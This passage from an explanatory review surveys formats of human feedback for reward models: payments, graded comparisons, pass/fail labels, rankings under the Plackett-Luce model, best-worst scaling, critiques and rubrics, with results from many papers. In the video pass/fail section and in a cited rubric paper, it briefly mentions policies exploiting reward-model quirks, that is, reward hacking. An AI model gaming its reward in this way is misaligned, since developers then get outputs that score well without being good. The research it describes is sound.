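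Developers can collect judgments of separate qualities without using ratings. Tournesol asks contributors to compare videos on up to ten criteria, and Hoang and colleagues found that most of the criteria were only weakly correlated, with a few exceptions such as reliability and clarity. The experts who judged Chinese paintings for PPAINT compared them on five qualities. The case for separate scores therefore supports judging several qualities, whether by rating or by comparison.

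### Why wins on different prompts cannot be added up

Strength of preference matters because training improves some responses at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation examples while training a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Comparisons don't show whether the improvements elsewhere outweighed the harm to these examples.

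Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always select the model its developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it has. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to prompt 1, model 2 gives the better answer to prompt 2, and they behave identically otherwise. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about prompt 2 and so prefers model 2. Both developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce the same comparisons. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both, and one of them doesn't get the model they prefer.

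In their example, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 units on each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

The Bradley-Terry model can infer the size of a gap from comparisons by using the share of votes, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that this share reflects how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with its importance. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and the same is true of a dangerous medical error, so the model would give both pairs almost the same margin.

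The theorem does not rule out other kinds of comparison. A developer could say which of two whole models is better, or which of two corrections matters more. These are still simple choices, but they would distinguish the two developers in the proof. They are also harder to make, and Whitfill and Slocum note that a person might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

The theorem also doesn't require absolute ratings. In an appendix, Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically if they differ only by one positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. To choose a policy, a developer therefore needs to know how much better one response is than another, on the same scale across prompts, but not how good any single response is.

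### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured these gaps in money. They hired five labellers, who marked the better response in over 25,000 pairs and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If $w$ is the payment for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Labellers reported anecdotally that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers then trained one policy on the payments, using a version of DPO adapted to them, and another on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the policy trained on payments predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error than the policy trained on choices.

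They take this to show that the payments contain information that the Bradley-Terry model does not recover from choices. That is probably right, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because only one of the two policies was trained to minimise the error being measured. Even if the payments had been mostly noise, squared-error training would have limited that policy's errors by keeping its predictions small, whereas ordinary DPO does not constrain their size in this way.

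Their cleanest test of whether payments lead to better decisions used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. In a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact reward gap for each pair, training on gaps achieved 50% higher average reward than training on choices. The simulation contained no human error, so it shows that knowing the gaps is useful but doesn't test whether people can report them.

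The results of full training on the human payments were much weaker:

| Measure | Choices only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response, all held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

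The pattern fits the theory, since training on payments lost some accuracy on style and gained some on substance. But both policies were close to chance over all pairs, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, training on payments scored 65% over all pairs and the other method scored 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, both scored 34%. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

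The labels have weaknesses too. Nobody paid any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds hypothetical and real payments broadly similar, but that research concerns ordinary goods, and few people have experience paying for a better chatbot answer. The labellers agreed on only about 67% of a small shared set, and only one labeller judged each training pair. Some labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of sums of money. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation, which assumes that differences in spread come from the labellers and not from the pairs they saw.

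Their argument gives little support to ordinary ratings. They deny that a Likert scale measures amounts, since a response rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5. By their own appendix, such ratios don't matter. Each step on the scale must instead be worth the same, so that moving from 1 to 2 is as valuable as moving from 4 to 5, and a five-point scale doesn't guarantee this either. If a dangerous medical answer gets 1 and a safe one gets 5, while a clumsy answer gets 3 and a polished one gets 4, then correcting the danger counts for only as much as four such improvements in style.

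### Graded comparisons

Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", are a cheaper compromise. They cancel differences in how strict annotators are but keep some information about how much better one option is. But annotators also differ in how freely they use the ends of a scale, and subtracting one score from another does not remove this difference. Hoang and colleagues found that one Tournesol contributor kept the slider near the middle while another pushed it towards the extremes, even though they judged similar videos.

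Meta, like Anthropic, has collected such grades without making full use of them. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, annotators for its Llama 3 models used four levels of preference, but the training treated the top two levels as the same and dropped the pairs in the other two. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose turning each grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. A clear win for response 1 is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. With $m$ as the reward margin of response 1 over response 2, the loss becomes

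$$L = -Z\log\sigma(m) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-m)$$

For $Z = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. For $Z = 0.75$ the loss is smallest at $m = \ln 3$ (about 1.1), and for a tie at $m = 0$. Even a single judgment of slight preference therefore limits the margin.

They proved that finer grades should help a reward model generalise, because the labels contain less random variation. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response 1. A forced choice gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a tie option that counts as 0.5, annotators could average 0.8 by choosing a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, which lowers the variance to 0.06. If the scale included 0.8 itself, the variance could fall to zero. Formally, finer grades never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can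 fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on errors on new data.

The proof assumes that the grades are right on average, meaning that the mean of $Z$ equals the share of the population who prefer response 1. Annotators who habitually say "slightly better" when 95% of people would agree with them violate this assumption, and more data won't correct the resulting bias. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

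The researchers tested the theory on simulated grades that satisfy the assumption by design. They treated a large reward model's probabilities as the true ones and drew labels from them to train two small reward models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose examples came from outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
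| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On held-out examples from the training dataset, all the labels did about equally well. In a second experiment with a fixed number of examples, replacing some of the wins with ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy. These results show what well-calibrated grades could achieve, but no human gave any of the grades. (NVIDIA later collected human graded comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, which makes a test on matched data possible.)

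Liu, Pan and colleagues also treat a grade such as "much better" as an estimate of how many people would agree, which is not the meaning Whitfill and Slocum need. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting a dangerous medical error would then both get the top grade, so finer grades would reduce noise without helping a developer weigh one prompt against another. If annotators instead use the grades to express importance, the labels help with that problem, but the assumption behind the generalisation proof no longer holds. Annotators who are asked only "how much better?" could report either agreement or importance.

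### Pass or fail instead of finer scales

Recording absolute quality doesn't require a fine scale. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for AI-generated video using pass-or-fail labels instead of five-point ratings or comparisons. Annotators passed or failed each video on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match to the prompt. The researchers argue that annotators disagree about the middle of a scale, where the line between a 3 and a 4 is arbitrary, and that two videos made from the same prompt are often too similar to compare reliably. When five annotators tried both pass-or-fail labels and comparisons on a subset of the videos, they agreed 77% of the time on pass or fail and 55% of the time on comparisons.

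Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because agreement by chance is more common when there are only two possible answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. Pass or fail still has a clear advantage, which is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for paintings. But the tasks differ. An annotator can spot an extra finger in a single video, while the composition of a painting is easier to judge next to another painting. Lian and colleagues did not run the same test on five-point ratings.

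The reward model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one video that passed and one that failed, even when their prompts differed. Such pairs put the scores for all prompts on a common scale. Accuracy was about the same as with pairs from the same prompt, but pairing across prompts also allowed training on prompts with only one video.

They also paired passing videos with each other as ties, using the loss that Liu, Pan and colleagues use for ties. Without these pairs, the reward model can score one passing video far above another because of an irrelevant feature, which a policy can then exploit. Adding the ties barely changed accuracy (77.6% to 78.3%), but after optimisation the video model's score on a benchmark of human-figure realism rose from 0.869 to 0.900. Treating failed videos as ties too removed nearly all of this gain, since one failed video may be much worse than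 another.

Treating two passing videos as tied makes sense only if all videos that pass are equally good in that respect. Lian and colleagues advise checking this for each quality before using the method. For text, "gives the correct year" would qualify, but "explains the novel clearly" would not, because one acceptable explanation can still be much clearer than another.

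## The case for ranking several responses at once

Ranking several responses at once yields more comparisons for the amount an annotator reads. An annotator who ranks K responses to one prompt also shows which is better in each of the K(K−1)/2 possible pairs. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. To judge 36 unrelated pairs, the annotator would have to read up to 36 prompts and 72 responses.

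OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT to collect comparisons faster, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. At six to 36 pairs each, that is between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_K$ the bottom one, the probability of the ranking is

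$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The annotator picks A first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 0.665, and then picks B over C with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.731. The correct order has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. To train a reward model on full rankings, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's ranking.

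### Why the implied pairs are not independent

The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses provide much less information than 36 separate comparisons. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds nothing. In the example, the probabilities of the correct order in the three pairs are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. If the pairs were independent, there would be a 13% chance of a circular result, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible in a ranking. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them provides at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could provide.

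Errors in these pairs are also correlated. An annotator who misreads one of nine responses may get the eight pairs that include it wrong, and all 36 pairs reflect one person's taste on one prompt.

When OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each of a prompt's K responses could appear in K−1 separate updates. OpenAI stopped the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their Bradley-Terry losses, which also improved accuracy on held-out data. This required less computation too, since the network had to process each response only once, which for nine responses means nine passes instead of 36. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. It doesn't add any evidence, so a developer measuring the amount of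 data should count prompts and annotators as well as pairs.

### Fitting the whole ranking or splitting it into pairs

InstructGPT's loss still splits each ranking into pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this approach with fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking. They assumed that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, but with enough data the full fit has less random error. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the full fit was more accurate when each ranking had four responses, and its advantage was larger with nine.

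For limited data, the guarantees from Zhu and colleagues favour splitting each ranking into pairs, because the error bound for fitting whole rankings grows with K, the number of responses ranked, and the bound for splitting does not. They think the first bound grows only because their analysis is loose. The more serious doubt is whether real annotators follow the model.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that comparisons between pairs with no response in common are independent under the Plackett-Luce (PL) model. A developer could put several copies of A and B into one ranking of K responses and get K/2 independent comparisons of A with B, which would cut the number of queries roughly in proportion to K. But they warned that this saving "might be an artifact of the PL model", because one person is unlikely to judge each copy independently. The same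 doubt applies to rankings without copies, since an annotator who likes long answers will tend to favour the longer one in every pair, including pairs that have no response in common.

### Tests on robot tasks

Robotics researchers have compared the two ways of using rankings by training policies on the resulting rewards. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built ranked lists from ordinary pairwise comparisons. They inserted one clip of robot behaviour at a time into a growing list, using the comparisons to find its place. Each comparison yielded about 11 implied pairs on average.

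With 500 comparisons labelled automatically from the true reward, the average success rate over eight tasks was 40% with independently chosen pairs and 46% with ranked lists. When the researchers replaced $e^r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $r$, the increase was from 54% to 75%. One of the researchers also labelled 200 comparisons per method by hand for a single task, and ranked lists raised success from 38% to 78% with the usual formula and from 43% to 91% with the modified one. Comparing the same clip with several others therefore seems to help, probably because its place in the list shows roughly how good it is. But this supports choosing comparisons that overlap, which doesn't require an annotator to rank many responses at once.

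Once they had the lists, Choi and colleagues found that a loss on pairs usually worked better than a loss on whole lists. With 500 comparisons, the average success rate was 75% for the pairwise loss and 67% for the listwise loss. With 1,000, it was 83% and 70%. They describe the pairwise loss as more stable, but the variation between training runs doesn't clearly support this. The listwise loss varied less on six of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons, and on three with 1,000. The listwise loss may have done worse because it used only each clip's probability of coming first, instead of the full Plackett-Luce loss, and spaced its target scores evenly by rank.

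Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) ran a more direct test with an AI annotator in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing its task. Each training round used four queries, regardless of the number of images per query. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

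| Labels and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |

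The full fit and the split did not differ significantly at any ranking size after correction for multiple tests. Only the button task with five images appeared significant before correction, which raised its p-value from 0.045 to 0.405. Rankings had no clear advantage over single pairs, even though a ranking of five supplies ten times as many pairs per query. However, some of the averages had standard errors of around 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

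The choice of images may matter more than the loss. A smaller test on the drawer task used one ranking of three images per round. Picking the images from different stages of the task instead of at random raised success from 27% to 93% over three runs. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to rank responses that differ clearly in quality, although a reward model also needs to learn finer distinctions.

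### Middle positions and display order

The middle of a ranking is less reliable than the ends, even when annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model perfectly. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best response comes first 67% of the time and the worst comes last 70% of the time, but the middle one is in its correct place only 51% of the time because it can move either up or down. Requiring a complete ranking makes this worse, because annotators have to order responses they can't tell apart. Katkuri and colleagues told their model to give a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle.

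Longer lists are also harder to keep in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite research that recommends comparing no more than seven options, fewer than the nine that some InstructGPT annotators had to rank. AI annotators may have similar trouble. *HAF-RM* (2024), which introduces a method for training reward models, suggests that a language model might lose precision if it sorted eight responses in one step. The model instead ranked two groups of four, then ranked the top two from each group together.

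People often disagree even about which response is best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers picking the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

The order in which responses appear can also affect a ranking, as it can in two-way comparisons. A developer can check for this by showing a pair in both orders, but four responses can appear in 24 orders and nine in 362,880. Randomising the order averages out the effect over many rankings but doesn't remove it from any single one. If an annotator favours whichever response appears first, that response gains an advantage in all its pairs.

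### When the other responses change the result

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that adding a third response doesn't change the odds between the first two, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption fails when some responses are near-duplicates. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of people who choose between "dog" and "cat" as a favourite pet. If half choose each, adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" with half. With equal rewards for all three words, the Plackett-Luce model instead predicts a third for each.

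They showed that this can reverse what a reward model learns. They used GPT-3.5 to generate short answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 to generate more informative ones. A simulated annotator, also GPT-4, picked its favourite answer after being instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. Each training query contained one short answer and either one or three informative answers. The annotator chose an informative answer about 70% of the time in both cases. The reward model trained on pairs was right on about 70% of test comparisons, but the one trained on sets of four was right less than half the time.

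The cause is vote splitting. Three informative answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the short answer gets 30%, so the reward model gives the short answer the highest reward. Real sets of responses can easily be lopsided in this way because developers usually sample them from one language model, which produces some kinds of answer more often than others. Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two kinds of answer, assuming annotators care only about the kind. If the language model produces the more popular kind 80% of the time and annotators pick the best of four, more than 66% of annotators must prefer that kind for it to get the higher reward.

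But this annotator chose only a favourite, and full rankings can avoid the reversal. Suppose that 70% of annotators rank all three informative answers above the short one, the other 30% put the short one first, and everyone orders the informative answers at random. If the reward model gives the three informative answers the same reward, the best fit for each format implies the following:

| Format and loss | Implied share who prefer an informative answer to the short one |
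|---|---|
| Best of four, Plackett-Luce | 44% |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 70% |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 80% |

Only splitting recovers the true 70%. The full fit gets the direction right but exaggerates the preference, because it counts each placement of an informative answer above the short one as an independent choice. The full fit uses data more efficiently when the Plackett-Luce model is correct, but splitting can be safer when it isn't. Splitting doesn't help if the other responses change how an annotator sees a pair, for example if an excellent third answer makes a small error in one of the two look worse.

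### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees several responses, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. With four responses, these two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs. The remaining pair, the middle two, is usually the least reliable to compare. The format suits short lists, because with nine responses it ranks only 15 of the 36 pairs.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had annotators judge how positive or negative words and phrases are. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave more reliable results than a rating scale. They didn't compare it with full rankings, and words and phrases are much quicker to read than chatbot answers.

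Splitting the result into pairs would also prevent the reversal in the Oppenheimer example. The pair left out always consists of two informative answers, so the comparisons with the short answer still show the true 70%.

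## The case for written critiques and rubrics

A critique gives the reason for a judgment, which a reward model otherwise has to infer. Suppose an annotator is asked when *Frankenstein* was first published and prefers answer A, which is short and correct, to answer B, which is longer and wrong. The vote doesn't show whether the annotator cared about correctness or brevity, so if the two reasons were equally likely beforehand, the odds stay at 1 to 1. But the annotator might also write, "B gives 1831, but the first edition came out in 1818." If an annotator who cares about correctness would write something like this 80% of the time, and one who cares only about length would do so 5% of the time, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of correctness.

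Comparisons with long correct answers would also help, but someone has to suspect the problem before looking for them. A critique can rule out explanations that nobody thought to test. It can also show that identical labels have different causes. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most upvoted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct.

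Developers can give critiques to a reward model as input, train the model to write them, use them to produce improved responses, or turn them into criteria to check one by one.

### Critiques as input

The simplest method is to give a reward model a critique along with the response it scores. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 5,000 human comparisons. A language model wrote a short critique of each response separately, and the reward model received the response with its critique appended in both training and testing. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, the accuracy of a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base model rose from 72% to 85% on RewardBench's reasoning and coding pairs.

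Over the whole benchmark, 5,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo critiques beat 200,000 without critiques, so each critiqued comparison was worth at least 40 plain ones. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 comparisons matched about 90,000 plain ones, so each was worth about 18.

These exchange rates depended heavily on the setting. With 200,000 comparisons, adding Command R+ critiques made little difference. With a starting model already trained on a lot of preference data, critiques from five of the six models tested lowered average accuracy, and those from the sixth, GPT-4 Turbo, barely changed it. The critic models also had no access to the human annotator's choice, so the experiment shows that a strong model's observations can help a reward model, but it doesn't test the value of annotators' own reasons.

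### Critiques as something to learn to write

A generative reward model writes an assessment of two responses before choosing one. Developers often train it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct choices, but with only two options, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human-written ones from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. When the models chose correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34%. In one example, a model chose the better of two accounts of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accurate. The human critic had found historical errors in the account the model rejected.

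They therefore added a bonus for making the same main points as the human critic. An LLM judge extracts the core arguments from both critiques, leaving out nitpicks, and computes an F1 score $S$. This score is high only if the model covers most of the human's points and adds few others. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and } S \le 0.5 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

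where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Most comparisons have no human critique, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for them.

The paper reports that this bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. However, the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points, not three. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reran the method on two other starting models. It scored 0.3 points higher than rewarding correct choices alone on one model and 0.2 points lower on the other. Plain fine-tuning on the human critiques did worse than either.

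Li and colleagues got more out of the critiques by keeping their content. They used a strong language model to turn each human critique into a list of key points, then trained a smaller model to write such lists for comparisons without critiques. A checker marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's own critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique scores

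$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

so a misstated point costs more than an omitted one. When every attempt at a comparison fails, the reward model also sees the marked list and tries again. This method beat rewarding correct choices alone by 3.3 and 2.9 points on the two models, although only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons had human critiques. Some of that gain may come from the strong model that prepared the lists.

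### Marked passages rewritten into new pairs

Annotators can also mark the passages they dislike and have a language model fix them. In the *Frankenstein* example, the corrected version of response B would differ from the original only in the year. The two versions would have the same length and tone, so these can't explain why the corrected one is better.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tried this on long answers about documents. Annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in two answers, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. The model that wrote the answers then rewrote one disliked passage at a time, and each version formed a training pair with the next.

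This took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, against 419 for a plain choice. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so each pair of answers gives 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 training pairs, including the original choice. The time per training pair falls from 419 seconds to 44. The researchers trained policies directly on different sets of pairs, without a reward model, and had people compare the outputs. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses as in chess. The untrained model scored 1383.

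| Training pairs | Number | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and version with one passage fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of successive versions | 277 | 1620 |
| All successive versions | 1,303 | 1634 |

Training on all successive versions beat training on human choices, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points. The bottom three rows don't differ reliably, so having nearly five times as many pairs added little. CH-Wang and colleagues also caution against simply counting pairs. They didn't test having the model rewrite its answers without human marks, so part of the improvement may come from the rewriting itself instead of the annotators' reasons.

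### Criteria checked one by one

A rubric states the reasons in advance, and an annotator or LLM judge checks each one separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight. They used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A rubric for the *Frankenstein* question might look like this:

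| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Mary Shelley | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the year as 1818 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds some background on the novel | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.0/2.3 = 0.87 | 1.3/2.3 = 0.57 |

Some rubrics also include negative criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a response earns credit for each undesirable property it avoids.

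Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the grading rubrics. The model scored 23.9% when its reward was an LLM judge's rating from 1 to 10, and 34.8% when the judge also had a human-written rubric for each prompt. Model-written rubrics did about as well (35.9%) if the model writing them could see a reference answer, but worse (32.0%) if it couldn't. Because HealthBench grades by rubric, it probably favours policies trained on rubrics. In the rubric runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this generally worked better than adding up fixed weights, though developers can't see how much each criterion counted.

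Wang, Zeng and colleagues drew their criteria from human feedback. In their method, RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), a language model reads the written feedback in HelpSteer3 and extracts principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: no". They kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. A reward model then learned to answer yes or no for a given principle $p$, and its reward is

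$$r(x,y,p) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x,y,p) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x,y,p)$$

The table compares it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | RLBFF | RLBFF, same principle for every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 78.5% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 89.2% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 64.2% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
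| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% | 70.9% |

In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style. RLBFF's advantage was largest on these pairs, as one would expect if naming the principle stops a reward model from rewarding style instead of quality. But the researchers supplied a principle suited to each category of test. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, most of the advantage on JudgeBench disappeared.

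### Human and model-written rubrics

People rarely have time to write a rubric for every prompt, so developers often ask a language model to do it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a yes-or-no rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. LLM judges then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

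| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, human rubrics were 22 to 28 points better than the judges' own. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't close the gap. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that had assumed 3% and penalised the one that asked.

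Model-written rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and most of their criteria did not match any human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be valid. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models' rubrics for moral problems recovered much of the content of human rubrics and added relevant considerations. Many criteria are redundant. When Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, deleted a few criteria from each model-written rubric in a training set, the resulting reward model's accuracy changed by less than half a point.

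Three months after RubricBench, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the gap without human rubrics. They showed a language model pairs of preferred and rejected responses from HelpSteer3 and asked which criteria distinguished them. This produced about 1,000 criteria, and their system selects six for each new prompt using weights learned from the comparisons. On RubricBench, the same judge was 59.0% accurate with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the selected criteria and 83.1% with human rubrics. Giving the six criteria equal weight reduced accuracy to 64.3%.

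This result weakens the case for collecting written reasons, because it suggests that a large set of plain comparisons already contains many of them. But the two kinds of rubric made different mistakes. Each was right on about 13% of pairs where the other was wrong, and human rubrics did clearly better on safety (92.5% against 83.8%). For example, when a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text.

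### Reasons made up afterwards

The argument from the 16-to-1 odds assumes that annotators know why they chose a response and report it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Wu also recounts an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. People choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason.

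A reason invented after the choice can still be true of the response. If an annotator chose A for its brevity and noticed the wrong date in B only while writing the critique, "B gives 1831" is still correct and useful. Invented reasons are a bigger problem for matters of taste, where a critique is useful only as a report of what the annotator likes. Asking for the critique before the choice might help, but Wu did not test this.

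### What critics and rubric authors leave out

Even an honest critic mentions only some of what matters. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly at all on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have noticed different faults without disagreeing about any of them. If so, one person's critique is an incomplete list, and a reward model shouldn't treat anything the critique omits as approved.

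RLBFF's filter makes this worse by keeping only what all the annotators mention. The most common words in the principles it keeps are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". The filter may drop a fault that only one careful annotator spots, such as a wrong date.

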